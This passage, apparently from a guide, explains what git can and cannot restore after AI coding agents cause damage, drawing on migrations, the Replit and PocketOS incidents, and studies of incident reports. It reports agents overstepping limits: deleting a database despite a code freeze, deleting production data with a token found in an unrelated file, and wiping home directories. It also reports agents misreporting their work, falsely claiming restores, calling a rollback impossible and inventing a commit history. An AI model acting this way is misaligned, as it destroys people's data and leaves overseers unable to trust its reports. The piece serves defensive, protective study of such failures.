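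If `webapp` was one folder in a larger repository, `.git` would have been outside it, and a single `git restore` would have brought back every committed file. If `webapp` was the top of the project, as the `package.json` inside it may suggest, `.git` would normally have been inside it and been deleted with it, so the developer would have needed a copy somewhere else.

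## Databases, cloud services and files outside the repository

Pushing every commit protects against the loss of `.git`, but git still restores only the contents of tracked files in one project folder. An agent with a shell can reach much further. It can log in to a database, send requests to a cloud provider, email customers, or delete files anywhere the user can. A commit records none of these effects. At best, git has a file that describes or caused the thing that went wrong:

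| Where the effect is | Example from the web shop | What git can restore |
|---|---|---|
| Files elsewhere on the machine | The agent deletes the Documents folder | Nothing |
| Live data | It deletes orders from the hosted database | The script that creates the empty tables |
| Cloud resources | It deletes the server that runs the database | A file describing the server, if the team keeps one |
| Acts that others have already seen | It emails every customer a wrong price | The email template |

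Some git commands also have effects outside the repository. Abdelwahab mentions in *Your AI wants to nuke your database. Guardrails fix that* that users of the cloud platform Railway can trigger a deployment with `git push`. An agent that only edits, commits and pushes files can therefore change the running shop.

### A migration that drops a column

A migration is a script that changes the structure of a database, for example by adding a table or removing a column. Git tracks the script but not the database itself, which is easy to miss because developers usually commit migrations along with the code that depends on them.

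Suppose the shop's hosted database has a `customers` table with 4,000 phone numbers in a column called `phone`. The developer asks the agent to simplify the order form. The agent removes the phone field from `app.py`, writes a migration and runs it on the hosted database with the password from `.env`:

```
ALTER TABLE customers DROP COLUMN phone;
```

The coding agent commits `app.py` and the migration file together, and the shop works. The next day the delivery company asks for a customer's number. The developer runs `git revert HEAD`, which undoes the commit, and puts the old `app.py` back online.

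The old code queries the database for each customer's phone number, and the database returns an error because it has no such column. Every page that loads a customer record now fails, so a shop that was missing some phone numbers before the revert can no longer take orders.

| Step | Does `app.py` expect `phone`? | Does the database have it? | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before the agent's change | Yes | Yes, with 4,000 numbers | Shop works |
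| After the commit and migration | No | No | Shop works without phone numbers |
| After `git revert` | Yes | No | Shop fails |
| After adding the column back | Yes | Yes, but it is empty | Shop works, old numbers missing |

The revert also deletes the migration file, although the database still has the migration applied. Redgate's *Implementing a roll back strategy*, a guide to the migration tool Flyway, warns that Flyway's validation then fails. Flyway can still reverse the migration if the matching undo script exists, but the revert deletes that script too if the agent added it in the same commit. This is only a nuisance, because the developer can retrieve the script from the earlier commit.

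Adding the column back before reverting the code would have been safer. The old `app.py` can't run without the column, while the new one can ignore it as long as the database allows the column to be empty.

Redgate's *Undo migrations* suggests keeping the database compatible with every version of the code in production. Following this advice, the shop's agent would have removed the phone field from `app.py` but kept the database column until nobody expected to return to the old code. Reverting the code would then have restored the field, with the 4,000 numbers still in the database.

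### What a "down" migration can bring back

A down migration, which Flyway calls an undo migration, reverses an earlier one. For the shop it would be:

```
ALTER TABLE customers ADD COLUMN phone text;
```

The script brings back the column but none of the numbers, because it contains only the column's name and type. *Migration Operations*, part of the manual for the web framework Django, describes removing a field as reversible "apart from any data loss, which is irreversible". The field can be restored only if it allows empty values or has a default, because the database has to put something in the existing rows.

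Down migrations work best straight after a migration that only added things. In Redgate's example, a migration creates a table of cars, adds a column to the table of owners and inserts one car brand. The undo script restores the database to its earlier state by deleting the brand, the column and the table. A week later, the same script would also delete every car that users had entered since. Prisma, another migration tool, marks the rollback of an added column as destructive when a developer plans it. Its manual page *Rollbacks and recovery* suggests copying the column's data to another table first.

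A script can rename a column and rename it back without losing anything. But if a migration rounds every price in a shop to a whole number, no script can restore the original prices from the rounded ones, because prices ending in .49 and .20 both round down. Redgate makes an exception for data that never changes, such as a list of countries, because the undo script can insert it again.

Databases have their own form of undo, the transaction, which is a group of changes that the database applies either completely or not at all. According to Prisma, a PostgreSQL migration run that fails partway leaves the database as it was before. But once the database commits a transaction, the developer can no longer roll it back, so a database commit doesn't provide a version to return to as a git commit does. A migration that successfully drops the wrong column therefore usually leaves the developer dependent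 on a backup. PostgreSQL hides a dropped column instead of erasing its contents immediately, so a specialist might still extract some of the data from the disk, but no ordinary command does this.

Agents can also delete a whole database. In *Don't Let Your AI Agent Delete Your Production Database*, written for Prisma, Madden (2026) says that agents "keep wiping production databases" and presents the removal of Prisma's reset command as one protection. The article promotes a new version of Prisma, but a command that empties a database is still dangerous if an agent can run it with the live database's password.

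### A cleanup command that deleted a home directory

On 8 December 2025, a Reddit user called LovesWorkin reported that Claude Code had wiped their Mac. According to Docker, they had asked it to clean up packages in an old repository. Willison (2025) quotes the explanation that Claude gave the user after reading the log, which identifies the command:

```
rm -rf tests/ patches/ plan/ ~/
```

The first three arguments are folders in the project. The shell replaces the fourth, `~/`, with the path of the user's home directory, so the command also deleted the user's documents, application settings and the keychain, where macOS keeps passwords. Docker writes that Claude Code could no longer log in.

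If the command had stopped after `plan/`, git could have restored every committed file in the three folders. But it also included `~/`, the home directory, where developers normally keep their projects, so it probably deleted `.git` as well. In that case, only pushed commits would have survived. The personal files had presumably never been in a repository.

Docker says the user recovered nothing, because the Mac's solid-state drive had already erased the freed space. This is plausible but unconfirmed, and Docker sells a sandbox that prevents this kind of loss.

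Other agents have made similar mistakes in different ways:

- In another Claude Code report that Docker describes, the agent had accidentally created a folder named `~`. It later tried to remove the folder with `rm -rf ~`, which the shell took to mean the home directory.
- Willison (2026) quotes Thibault Sottiaux of OpenAI on a handful of deletions by GPT-5.6. The model would try to point `$HOME`, the setting that holds the home directory's path, at a temporary folder, and then delete the real home directory by mistake. Sottiaux said this was most common when Codex ran with full access and no sandbox.
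- AI Incident Database's *Incident 1671* covers the investor Matt Shumer, who reported losing most of the files in his Mac home directory to a GPT-5.6 Sol agent in July 2026. He stopped the command while it was running.

In *Cursor Agent Completely Wiped My C*, the user had only asked the agent to clone a git repository. The agent decided that an old build folder might need clearing first. Its delete command passed through two Windows shells that treat quotation marks differently, which mangled the path. The command then deleted hundreds of thousands of files across the drive, including a desktop folder of scripts that the agent had written over many months for the user's business. The user didn't use GitHub and had no other backups.

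Synchronization services sometimes help recover files that git can't. Docker also describes how Claude Cowork, Anthropic's agent for general office tasks, deleted 15 years of family photos while organizing the desktop of Nick Davidov's wife. The deletion bypassed the Mac's Trash, but Davidov got the photos back from iCloud, which keeps deleted files for 30 days.

### Replit's deletion during a code freeze

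In July 2025, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software-business community SaaStr, was building an app with the coding agent of Replit, an online development platform. Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live company database during a code freeze, when nobody is supposed to change the program.

According to SaaStr, the database held 1,206 records of executives and more than 1,196 company profiles. After its queries returned no results, the agent ran destructive commands despite eleven warnings in capital letters not to make changes. SaaStr adds that Replit had no way to enforce a freeze, so the warnings were only text for the model to follow.

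Git could have restored any committed version of the app's code, but not the records, which were stored in the database. Replit's own rollback feature restored them. According to Replit's documentation, quoted by The Stack, a rollback includes "any database changes" as well as edits to files.

The agent told Lemkin that a rollback was impossible and that it had destroyed every version of the database, so he almost didn't try one. In posts reproduced by LatestLY, he wrote that this was wrong and that "the rollback did work". An agent's claim that data is gone deserves as much checking as its claim that a command is safe.

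The recovery also involved some luck. SaaStr had not realized that the development and live versions of the app shared a database. The shared database let the agent reach live records during development work, and it probably also explains why rolling back the development environment restored the live data. Replit later announced separate databases, with the agent limited to the development one by default. That is a clear improvement, but a developer with two databases needs to know whether the rollback covers both.

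The AI Incident Database also lists a July 2026 case in which GPT-5.6 Sol reportedly deleted an engineer's production database during local testing.

### PocketOS and its missing backups

Many teams describe their cloud resources (the servers, disks and services they rent from a provider) in configuration files kept in git. If an agent deletes a database server, the team can restore the file and create an identical server from it, but the new server's database will be empty. In *An AI agent destroyed this coder’s entire database*, Nolan (2026) describes one such loss by the engineer Alexey Grigorev, who had been using Claude Code to update a website.

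The loss at PocketOS, which makes booking software for car rental companies, is better documented because both the customer and the cloud provider, Railway, have described it. Crane's *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data* gives the founder's account. On 24 April 2026, Cursor's agent, running Claude Opus 4.6, was working in the company's staging environment, a copy of the system used for testing. It hit a credential mismatch and decided to fix it by deleting a volume, which is a storage disk on Railway. It searched for an API token, a string that lets a program give commands to Railway, and found one in an unrelated file. It then deleted the production database with a single request, in about nine seconds.

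PocketOS had created the token to manage its web domains. Crane complains that Railway never warned him the token could also delete volumes, and that it offered no tokens with narrower permissions. Abdelwahab, who works for Railway, says narrower tokens did exist but concedes that the process for creating one didn't make the choice obvious. Both agree that this token could delete production data.

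When Crane asked the agent for an explanation, it cited a rule against running "destructive/irreversible git commands", with force-pushes and hard resets as examples. A model's account of its own reasons is weak evidence of why it acted. Still, both examples do damage that a developer can often reverse with the reflog or another copy of the repository, and the rule doesn't mention deleting a disk full of customer data.

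The agent had deleted no code, so Git had nothing to restore. If PocketOS had committed its migrations, it could have used them to rebuild the tables but not to recover the reservations.

The data came back in two stages. Railway's ordinary backups seemed to have been deleted with the volume, so PocketOS first restored a backup that was three months old. On Saturday morning, customers arrived to collect rental cars, but the rental companies had no record of these customers. Crane spent the day helping to reconstruct bookings from payment records, calendars and confirmation emails.

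Restoring the old backup also caused a mismatch like the one in the web shop, this time between two live systems. Customers who had joined in the previous three months no longer had accounts in the PocketOS database, but Stripe, the company's payment service, was still billing them. Crane expected the cleanup to take weeks.

On Sunday, Crane announced that Railway had recovered the data. Crane and Railway's chief executive, Jake Cooper, both said the recovery took 30 minutes once they were in contact (Leib, 2026, *'Rogue' AI agent from Cursor goes haywire, deletes company's entire database*). Before that, Crane had waited more than 30 hours without learning whether recovery was possible. Abdelwahab explains that Railway keeps separate disaster backups at another site, and that the deletion had made the customer's own backups look unavailable in the dashboard. Retellings based only on Crane's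 first post wrongly describe the loss as permanent.

Still, a Railway customer could not have counted on this outcome. In *Postgress volume lost*, another customer asked for help with a volume deleted on 13 April, eleven days before the PocketOS incident. A Railway employee replied that deletion through the API was immediate and permanent, and that the 48-hour recovery window applied only to deletions made in the dashboard. An agent that deleted a volume through the API therefore had no recovery window. After the PocketOS incident, Railway extended the 48-hour window to the API.

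### Published packages, sent messages and leaked secrets

Some effects are hard to undo because other people have acted on them or learned from them. If the agent publishes a faulty version of a software package, reverting the commit corrects the source code, but every project that installed the faulty version still has it. The developer has to publish a corrected version and persuade people to update. If the agent emails the wrong price to every customer, the developer can send a correction, but some customers may have ordered at the wrong price before it arrives.

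A leaked password or token is a more serious example. If the agent commits a `.env` file containing a database password and pushes it to a public repository, rewriting the history doesn't remove the file from copies that other people have already made. Even if it did, anyone who had read the password could still use it.

The PocketOS case shows why an agent that can read a token can cause damage outside the repository. Railway's API carried out the deletion because the token was valid, as it would have for one of the company's own deployment scripts. Nothing in the request showed that Crane hadn't wanted the deletion. The token was also long-lived, so it would have kept working for anyone who had copied it.

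The developer therefore has to revoke the secret, which here means changing the shop's database password. This should come before any work on the git history, because the old password would still work during the cleanup. The shop will probably be unable to reach its database until the developer gives it the new password, but a few minutes offline is usually worth it to keep strangers out of the customer records.

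Revoking a password prevents further use but doesn't reverse what someone has already done with it. If an outsider copied the customer table, every row is still in place and the shop runs normally, so the developer would have to look for signs of the copying in the database's access logs, if those logs exist.

Some leaked information can't be revoked. If the agent had pushed a file of 4,000 customer phone numbers instead of a password, the developer could take the file down but couldn't give the customers new numbers.

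## How often reported damage was noticed and reversed

Three studies from 2026 collected public reports of damage by coding agents. They are the best evidence so far on the fifth recovery condition, that someone notices the damage and knows which version to restore. They also show how recovery attempts turned out, though people tend to report the worst cases publicly.

### Recovery in 290 public reports

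Zhong and colleagues collected 290 reports of agents misusing the filesystem between February 2024 and March 2026. Most (205) were GitHub issues. The rest came from social media (31), product forums (25), blog posts (18) and the National Vulnerability Database, a US government list of security flaws (11). Claude Code accounts for 97 reports, Codex for 61 and Cursor for 37. The researchers left out duplicates and cases where the user had asked for the destructive action.

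The reports included 158 incidents with confirmed harm, 49 exploits in which someone demonstrated an attack, and 83 weaknesses with no demonstrated harm. The results below cover only the 207 incidents and exploits, and each row leaves out reports where the answer was unknown.

| Question | Share of reports |
|---|---|
| What did the agent do? | Wrote or overwrote files 44%, deleted files 39%, leaked secrets 17% |
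| Did the harm reach outside the project? | Yes 42% |
| How did the agent react? | Carried on as if nothing had happened 68%, admitted the harm 21%, made false claims about it 11% |
| When did the user notice? | Immediately 83%, later 10%, never 8% |
| Could the user recover? | Easily 31%, with substantial effort 29%, not fully 40% |

The researchers labeled 100 reports by hand to settle their definitions, then had an agent label all 290 and reviewed its output. They don't report how closely independent labelers agreed, so differences of a few percentage points may not mean much.

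The 40% consists of 23% with a total loss and 17% with a partial loss, such as the loss of uncommitted work. An easy recovery might take one `git checkout`, while a harder one might rely on backups. One user, for example, used backups to recover a 2,200-line file that Codex had deleted as unnecessary.

The 40% includes reports about leaked passwords or personal files that were never in a repository, where git could not have helped, so it is not git's failure rate. The study doesn't compare committed files with the rest, which would test the weak form of the belief. Still, 60% of the reports with a known outcome describe damage that someone could reverse, even though people rarely report trivial losses to a bug tracker.

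Some losses reported as permanent may have been reversible with git. Zhong and colleagues list the dropped stash in Claude Code issue 22638 as permanently deleted, but git could probably have restored it. In another case on their list, an attempted recovery made the damage worse. Claude Code had deleted a repository's `.git` folder, which held at least 76 unpushed commits, and then silently discarded all the code while trying to recover.

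### The 3,421 deleted lines

*What Breaks When LLMs Code?* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026) started with 16,586 GitHub issues about 13 coding models and tools. A vote among three language models narrowed these to 789 that appeared to describe safety failures, and human annotators confirmed 547. They labeled 134 as destructive operations and 170 as causing data loss, and some issues received both labels.

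Neither number is a count of permanent losses. Al Hasan and Biswas define a destructive operation as an irreversible command that permanently deletes something, but they don't separately label whether anyone recovered it. They put 150 issues at the top of their severity scale, for irreversible harm, and 176 at the level below, for severe harm that takes a lot of work to repair. One of their examples of irreversible harm is the deletion of 3,000 lines of working code. Git could restore those lines with one command if someone had committed them.

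In Claude Code issue 6787, a user described an eight-hour session in which the agent deleted 3,421 lines of working code and added 555 lines that didn't work. The user reported that the system failed completely, with "23 days of development work compromised". Al Hasan and Biswas cite this example in their table of failure types, but they write that the agent destroyed 23 days of work. That is a stronger claim, because compromised work may still be in the Git history.

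They don't say whether the developer had committed the code, and the exact line counts don't settle it. The counts could have come from `git diff --shortstat`, which can count a deleted line only if git has a stored version that contains it. In that case, the old code was still in the repository when someone counted. But the counts could also have come from Claude Code, which keeps its own tally of lines added and removed in a session without relying on git.

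What git could have done depends on when the developer last committed:

| Commits of the affected code | What git could restore | What would be lost |
|---|---|---|
| One just before the session | Everything from before the session | Any good work from the eight hours |
| The last one a week earlier | The week-old version | A week of edits |
| None in 23 days | Nothing | All of it, unless an editor or session log had copies |
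| Many during the session, good and bad | Every committed version | Little, but someone has to find the last good one |

The last row describes the best position, but it requires the most judgment. Over eight hours of debugging, an agent can fix one part of a program while breaking another, so there may be no commit where everything worked.

### Late detection with the history intact

Yan reconstructed 30 episodes in detail from 28 GitHub issues about Claude Code, Codex and Gemini CLI. In each episode, an agent's action or a change in its controls differed from what the user expected. Users noticed this during the action in 9 episodes, after it but before further effects in 5, and only after damage in 16.

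This is compatible with the larger study's finding that 83% of users noticed immediately, because the two studies measure different things. A developer who sees an empty folder one second after `rm -rf` has noticed immediately, but also after the damage. Yan also found no report in which the user noticed a problem before the action began, partly because the study only included reports of real consequences, which excludes cases where a developer read a bad request and rejected it.

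People usually notice when a whole project disappears. Smaller deletions are easier to miss, and Zhong and colleagues point out that a user may not notice deleted code when the errors disappear with it.

Late detection can matter even when git still has all the files. At 3:33 in the morning, a commit removed 876 files from a repository shared by ten Claude Code sessions. It was made during a session about adding a connection feature to an audio transcription tool, and nobody had asked for a deletion. The commit message sounded routine, so only the number of changed files in VS Code revealed the deletion.

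Recovery was simple at that point. But the files were now untracked, so if the developer had kept editing them, git would not have stored the new edits until someone added the files again. If an agent had then run `git clean -f -d` to tidy up, it would have deleted the files, and the old commit could have restored only the earlier versions.

When damage is noticed late, the backups can contain it too. In one of Yan's episodes, a Claude Code user kept safety rules in subfolders of a project. The harness loaded them only when the agent opened files with one tool, but the agent was using shell commands. One command wrote a null byte, an invisible character that doesn't belong in ordinary text, into a Markdown file. The damaged file was then committed, pushed, synchronized and backed up. Days later the user noticed that git had begun treating the file as binary, and restoring it from backup brought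 back the corruption.

More copies would have helped this user only if one predated the null byte. Git is good at storing such copies, but the user has to find the right one. `git log <filename>` lists the commits that changed a file. If a test can detect the damage, `git bisect` can find the first bad commit by repeatedly halving the range, so searching 1,000 commits takes about ten tests.

Some damage goes unnoticed for much longer than that. Al Hasan and Biswas describe a developer who asked Claude Code to set up a small development database on Microsoft's cloud service, Azure. The agent chose an expensive type, and the developer found out six months later from a bill for $2,400. Git couldn't have helped with the bill, but a delay that long would matter for code too, because by default the reflog protects a commit dropped from a branch for only about a month.

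### When the agent's account is wrong

Users often learn what happened from the agent, which may be mistaken or invent an answer. Al Hasan and Biswas labeled 86 issues as deception, meaning that the agent claimed to have done something without evidence that it had. Another 53 involved fabricated evidence, such as fake test logs. These labels describe the agent's output, not its intentions.

Several of the cases concern git itself:

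- In Claude Code issue 8549, the agent said it had reverted an unauthorized change to a configuration file and that `git diff` showed no changes. The changes were still there.
- In issue 7268, the agent invented a commit history to explain a crash that its own edits had caused.
- In a report that Zhong and colleagues list, Codex deleted uncommitted files twice and then falsely claimed to have restored them from git.

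A developer can check all three claims by running `git diff`, `git log` or `git status` directly and opening the files. This is an argument against leaving git entirely to the agent, which Willison's guide encourages. The agent may well be able to restore a file, but its statement that it has done so isn't enough evidence that the file was restored.

Agents may notice more damage if they can see what their commands changed. In 11 tests with hidden damage, an experimental filesystem called YoloFS listed the file changes for Claude Code after each command. Claude Code reversed the damage in 8 tests and accepted it as part of the task in the other 3.

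### Which record of the project is real

Yan found a description of the repair work in 19 of the 30 reports. The repair took little effort in 1 of them, moderate effort in 11, high effort in 5 and extreme effort in 2. Some of the other 11 users may have recovered in seconds and seen no reason to mention it, so the usual effort was probably lower than in these 19.

Users' interventions contained the problem fully in 6 episodes, partly in 8 and not at all in 8. Nobody intervened in 5 episodes, and the result was unknown in 3. One Gemini CLI user typed "STOP" after the agent began making unrequested edits. The agent stopped editing but ran `git checkout` to reverse its edits, without checking whether the files also contained the user's uncommitted work.

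In other episodes, users had to work out which version of the project or conversation was current before they could recover anything. Several Codex Desktop users resumed an interrupted task and saw the conversation jump back to an older point, although their later work was still saved on disk. The program had stored a usage figure as a decimal, `82.0`, which its code for reading the history couldn't decode. The program skipped that record and reused a record number, and the displayed history then stopped advancing.

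Yan confirmed this explanation in the source code. OpenAI merged a fix on 2 September 2026, but it only prevented new cases. People whose history was already stuck had to edit the saved files by hand.

Suppose this happens in the web shop after the agent has finished and committed the discount code in `checkout.py`. The resumed conversation ends before that work, but the files on disk and `git log` include it. A developer who trusts the conversation could damage the finished work by asking the agent to write the discount code again, or by restoring older files to match the conversation.

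Another Codex Desktop user faced this choice after two restarts. The newer conversation had disappeared, and an old checkpoint had reappeared with a Continue button. The user sensibly didn't press it, because that might have repeated work with real effects. Git could have shown whether the code was already there, but not whether an earlier run had sent an email or changed a database.

A harness can also restore an old state without the user requesting it. Zhong and colleagues list a report in which Copilot rolled a whole codebase back to an earlier version when the user reopened a session, and the user lost hours of work. In another report, the coding agent Cline renamed `.git` to `.git_disabled` while it edited files. It was interrupted before it changed the name back, so the project appeared to have no history. Restoring the original name would probably have brought the history back, but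 someone who didn't know this might have started a new repository instead.

### Restores that overwrite later work

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, set three requirements for restoring a state exactly:

1. Someone recorded the complete earlier state.
2. The person or agent undoing the change can write that state back without needing anyone else to act.
3. Nobody outside has seen, received or acted on the changed state.

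The second requirement goes beyond the five recovery conditions, because Ana may have the right commit on her laptop but lack permission to replace the shared branch. The third is stricter than requiring the effect to stay inside the repository, because an outsider may read or copy a bad commit before anyone reverses it.

Restoring a file exactly as it was before a mistake may erase good work done since. To test this, Waghmare and Sufi made small text files, applied an agent's edit and, in some cases, added a later legitimate edit. They then tried three ways to undo the agent's edit. The first restored a saved copy of the whole file. The second did so only if the file hadn't changed since the agent's edit. The third used a three-way merge, which compares versions of the file to remove the agent's change while keeping later ones.

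They used four versions of each test, with different characters and line endings, and all four gave the same results:

| What happened after the agent's edit | Restore the whole file | Restore only if unchanged | Three-way merge |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | Original restored | Original restored | Original restored |
| Someone edited another paragraph | Later work erased | Stopped, later work kept | Agent's edit removed, later work kept |
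| Someone edited the same line | Later work erased | Stopped, later work kept | Stopped, later work kept |

Ordinary git commands differ in the same way. `git restore --source` with an old commit writes back the whole file, while `git revert` uses a three-way merge to reverse one commit. Suppose the agent breaks the tax calculation in `checkout.py` on Monday and the developer adds gift cards to the same file on Tuesday. Restoring the version from before the agent's change fixes the tax calculation but removes the gift cards. Reverting the agent's commit could fix the tax calculation and keep the gift cards, as long as the two changes don't overlap.

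If the developer committed the gift cards on Tuesday, even the careless restore does little harm, because git still has that version. Otherwise, the restore destroys the only copy. Committing or copying the current files before restoring anything is therefore worthwhile, even when they contain a known mistake.

Waghmare and Sufi also tested git itself. An agent made a commit, and they undid it with `git reset --soft HEAD~1`, which moves the branch back one commit without changing the staging area or the files. For an ordinary commit, this reversed the commit exactly, even when the staged version of a file differed from the one on disk.

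It failed when someone else had committed after the agent:

```
before the undo:   A --- agent --- colleague
after the undo:    A --- agent
```

The command removed the colleague's commit from the branch and left the agent's mistake in place, because `HEAD~1` means the commit before the latest one, no matter who made the latest. The colleague's file was still on disk, and the reflog would normally still have the commit. But a developer who assumed the undo had worked could push the wrong history. In the same tests, first checking whether the agent's commit was still the latest stopped the undo and kept the colleague's work.

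The less obvious exception involved an unfinished merge. While a merge is in progress, git keeps a record of it in `.git`, including a file called `MERGE_HEAD` with the ID of the commit to merge in. If an agent runs `git commit` at this point, git completes the merge and deletes the record. The soft reset restored the branch, the staging area and the files, but not this record.

The project looks right afterwards, so the problem is easy to miss. But the next `git commit` creates an ordinary commit with one parent, and git has no record that the other branch was merged. Merging that branch again later may raise the same conflicts. Waghmare and Sufi do not call the state unrecoverable, since they tested only this one way of undoing the commit. The merge commit should still be in the reflog, so a developer who notices in time can return to it.

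The same problem appeared in a database test. An agent had created a table, and someone later added a row to it. Deleting the table returned the database to exactly its original state but also destroyed the new row. A check that only compared the result with the original would have passed.

The experiments used small, artificial files and databases, and each change finished before the next began. They show that common ways of undoing a change can lose good work, but they don't measure how often developers lose work this way.

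### Why no failure rate follows

These studies can't show how often an agent session ends in permanent loss, because they include only problems that someone reported. Al Hasan and Biswas state that they can't estimate the probability of failure for a task, and that issue trackers overrepresent severe, visible failures. Yan chose well-documented cases and warns against reading the counts as rates.

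Successful git recoveries are especially likely to go unreported, because most people wouldn't post about a loss that git had already reversed. In *we've accidentally deleted a large portion of the code*, a Cursor user quotes an agent that noticed its own bad edit during a debugging run and decided to use `git restore` "again". The user called the problem "not a show-stopper" and mainly asked whether Cursor tracked it.

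Uneven reporting could make easy recoveries look much rarer than they are. Suppose agents cause 1,000 losses and git easily reverses 900 of them. If people report 1% of those 900 and 20% of the other 100, there will be 9 reports of easy recoveries and 20 of harder cases. Easy recoveries would make up 31% of the reports, the same share Zhong and colleagues found, even though they made up 90% of the losses. These reporting rates are invented, and nobody has measured the real ones.

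The reports are biased in both directions. People can't report a loss they haven't noticed, so 83% is probably an overestimate of the share who noticed immediately. The cases in which users never noticed came from security researchers, who typically demonstrated silent theft of passwords. If an agent deleted a rarely used file and nobody has looked for it since, nobody will have filed a bug report. Companies may also deal with serious losses privately.

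Combining the three studies wouldn't solve this, because they all rely heavily on GitHub issues about some of the same products and can include the same incidents. The number of reports about a product also depends on how many people use it and where they complain, so Claude Code's 97 reports against Cursor's 37 don't show that Claude Code is more dangerous.

A useful failure rate would need a random sample of sessions, including those in which nothing went wrong. Researchers would also need:

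- a copy of the project folder from before and after each session, stored outside git, to find losses that nobody noticed
- a record of which files the developer had tracked, committed and pushed
- logs of commands that reached databases, cloud services or other folders
- a follow-up some weeks later, to learn what people noticed and what they recovered

Harness makers are best placed to collect this data, though many users would reasonably object to having their projects copied. Research on a large number of sessions is possible, as Yan cites a study of disagreements between developers and agents in 20,574 real sessions.

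Even 20,574 sessions might not be enough to show that permanent losses are rare. If researchers checked that many independent sessions and found no permanent loss, they could say with 95% confidence only that the rate was below about 1 in 6,900. At that rate, a developer who ran five sessions a day for 250 working days a year would have about a 17% chance of at least one permanent loss that year. Researchers would learn more by sampling heavily from sessions that start with uncommitted work or give the agent access to live data, then weighting the results by how common such sessions are.

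## Measures that widen what can be restored

A developer who doesn't know the failure rate can still check which of the five recovery conditions a project fails to meet and address each one. No single measure covers all five, and some popular ones cover less than a developer might expect from their names.

### Committing before and during a session

Before the agent starts work on the web shop, the developer commits `checkout.py` and adds `notes.md`. Git now has the good version of both, and `git status -s` prints nothing. It still has no copy of the ignored files, which show up only with another option, `git status -s --ignored`:

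```
!! .env
!! dev.sqlite3
```

This list is worth reading before a session, because every valuable file on it needs some protection other than git.

Starting from a clean working tree also makes damage easier to notice, because `git diff` then shows only what has changed since the session began.

A single commit at the start doesn't protect what the agent writes afterwards. In Noam_Kleiner's *First class support for temporary changes*, a feature request on Cursor's forum, another user recommends also committing after every step. The user finds this far more reliable than Cursor's own checkpoints, but admits that "you have to remember to do it". To keep the history readable, the developer can make the small commits on a separate branch and combine them into one with `git merge --squash`. The developer should keep that branch until the result has been in use for a while, since the squashed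 commit doesn't link to the small ones.

A script can do the remembering. These two git commands, run together before each of the agent's turns, save all uncommitted edits to tracked files without changing anything on disk:

```
git stash store -m "before agent" $(git stash create)
```

If the script had run just before a hard reset, the three hours of work on `checkout.py` would be in the stash list. The script doesn't save untracked files, and it prints an error when there is nothing to save.

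### A remote that the agent can't rewrite

Pushing keeps the history safe from anything that happens on the developer's machine, as long as the agent can't also damage the remote copy. Branch protection helps prevent that damage. When a team protects `main` on GitHub, GitHub by default rejects force-pushes to the branch and attempts to delete it. With this protection, Ana's agent in the earlier example could not have removed Ben's two commits.

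The rule covers only the branches it names. If it names only `main`, an agent can still force-push over a feature branch with a week of work on it. An administrator can switch the rule off, and so can an agent using an administrator's login. It is safer to give the agent a token that can push code but can't change the repository's settings.

A second remote copy gives less protection if it follows the first automatically, because force-pushed changes reach it too. When a mirror made with `git clone --mirror` updates, it overwrites its own branches with the force-pushed versions. Dated copies avoid this problem. For example, `git bundle create shop-2026-12-05.bundle --all` writes every branch and tag, with its history, to one file that the developer can store where the agent has no access.

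Replit makes this kind of backup automatically. According to Replit's *Git disaster recovery*, each app has a backup remote called `gitsafe-backup`, which syncs after every commit by the agent. The backup doesn't include uncommitted changes, and older projects may not have the remote.

Replit's instructions for replacing a corrupted `.git` folder leave out a necessary `git reset`. They tell the user to move the folder aside, put a bare clone (a copy of the history without working files) in its place, and copy the old configuration back. But a bare clone has no staging area, so until the user runs `git reset`, the `git status` that Replit suggests as a final check would list every committed file as deleted and the files on disk as untracked. Committing before the reset would record the deletion of the whole project, much as happened when the index file was missing in the repository with ten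 Claude Code sessions.

### Worktrees share one history

A worktree is an additional working folder for the same repository. The developer can create one for the agent:

```
git worktree add ../shop-agent -b refunds
```

The new folder `shop-agent` has the committed files, its own branch and its own staging area. A hard reset or `git clean` that the agent runs there doesn't affect the three hours of edits in the original folder. Separate worktrees would also have kept Prejsnar's subagents from overwriting one another's files.

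The history isn't isolated, because both folders use the same `.git`. If the agent runs `git stash clear`, it deletes the developer's stashes too. The agent can also delete most branches, prune dropped commits or rewrite the whole history for both folders. Git blocks only a few of these actions, such as deleting a branch that another worktree has checked out.

Ignored files also cause some trouble. The new folder has no `.env`, so the developer has to copy it there before the shop will run. If the copy has the password of the hosted database, the agent can still reach the customer records. `git worktree remove` stops if the folder contains modified or untracked files, but it doesn't count ignored ones, so it would delete an ignored test database that the agent spent an hour filling.

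A separate clone has its own `.git`, so git commands run inside it can't prune or rewrite the original's history. But an agent with a shell can open the original folder unless a sandbox prevents it.

### What harness checkpoints include

Checkpoints can contain the version of `checkout.py` from just before the agent's edit, even if the user never committed it to git. The user doesn't need to know how to use git.

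What a checkpoint saves depends on the harness:

| Harness | What it saves | Changes made by shell commands | Ignored files | Effects outside the project |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Code | Files it edits with its own tools, with a checkpoint at each prompt | No | Not documented | No |
| Cursor | The agent's code changes, at each prompt | No | Not documented | No |
| VS Code | Affected project files, before each request | No | Not documented | No |
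| Gemini CLI | The whole project, before each edit with a file tool | Only if a snapshot has the earlier version | No | No |

Anthropic documents Claude Code's limits in the most detail. Rewinding doesn't restore files changed by shell commands, and it usually skips edits by subagents. It also skips symbolic and hard links, which affects some shared settings files. Claude Code keeps file snapshots for the 100 most recent checkpoints in a session and by default deletes them about 30 days after the session last saved one. Whether it saves a file depends on which tool edited it, so it can probably restore a git-ignored file such as `.env` after a bad edit with its file-editing tools, but not after `rm .env`.

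VS Code's *Review and revert agent changes* warns that restoring a checkpoint doesn't reverse terminal commands, network requests, deployments or changes to external services, and directs users to git and to each service's own recovery tools. This is more useful than the usual reminder that checkpoints don't replace version control, because it includes other ways to recover.

Cursor says its checkpoints track only the agent's changes, not manual edits, and a staff reply in *Cursor 3* confirms that this is still true in the newer version. In *Incomplete rollback to the checkpoint when working with subagents*, from early 2026, a user reports that restoring a checkpoint rolled back only the main agent's changes. In *Agent wipes files; not recoverable through Agent Checkpoints*, git could restore a file that the checkpoint could not.

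According to Gemini CLI's *Checkpointing*, the harness saves more by committing all the project files to a second, hidden git repository in the user's home directory before it runs a file-editing tool. If it takes a snapshot at 10:00 and the agent deletes `notes.md` with `rm` at 10:05, restoring the snapshot brings the notes back, even if the user never added them to git. The copy is outside the project folder, so it survives the loss of that folder, but not the loss of the home directory.

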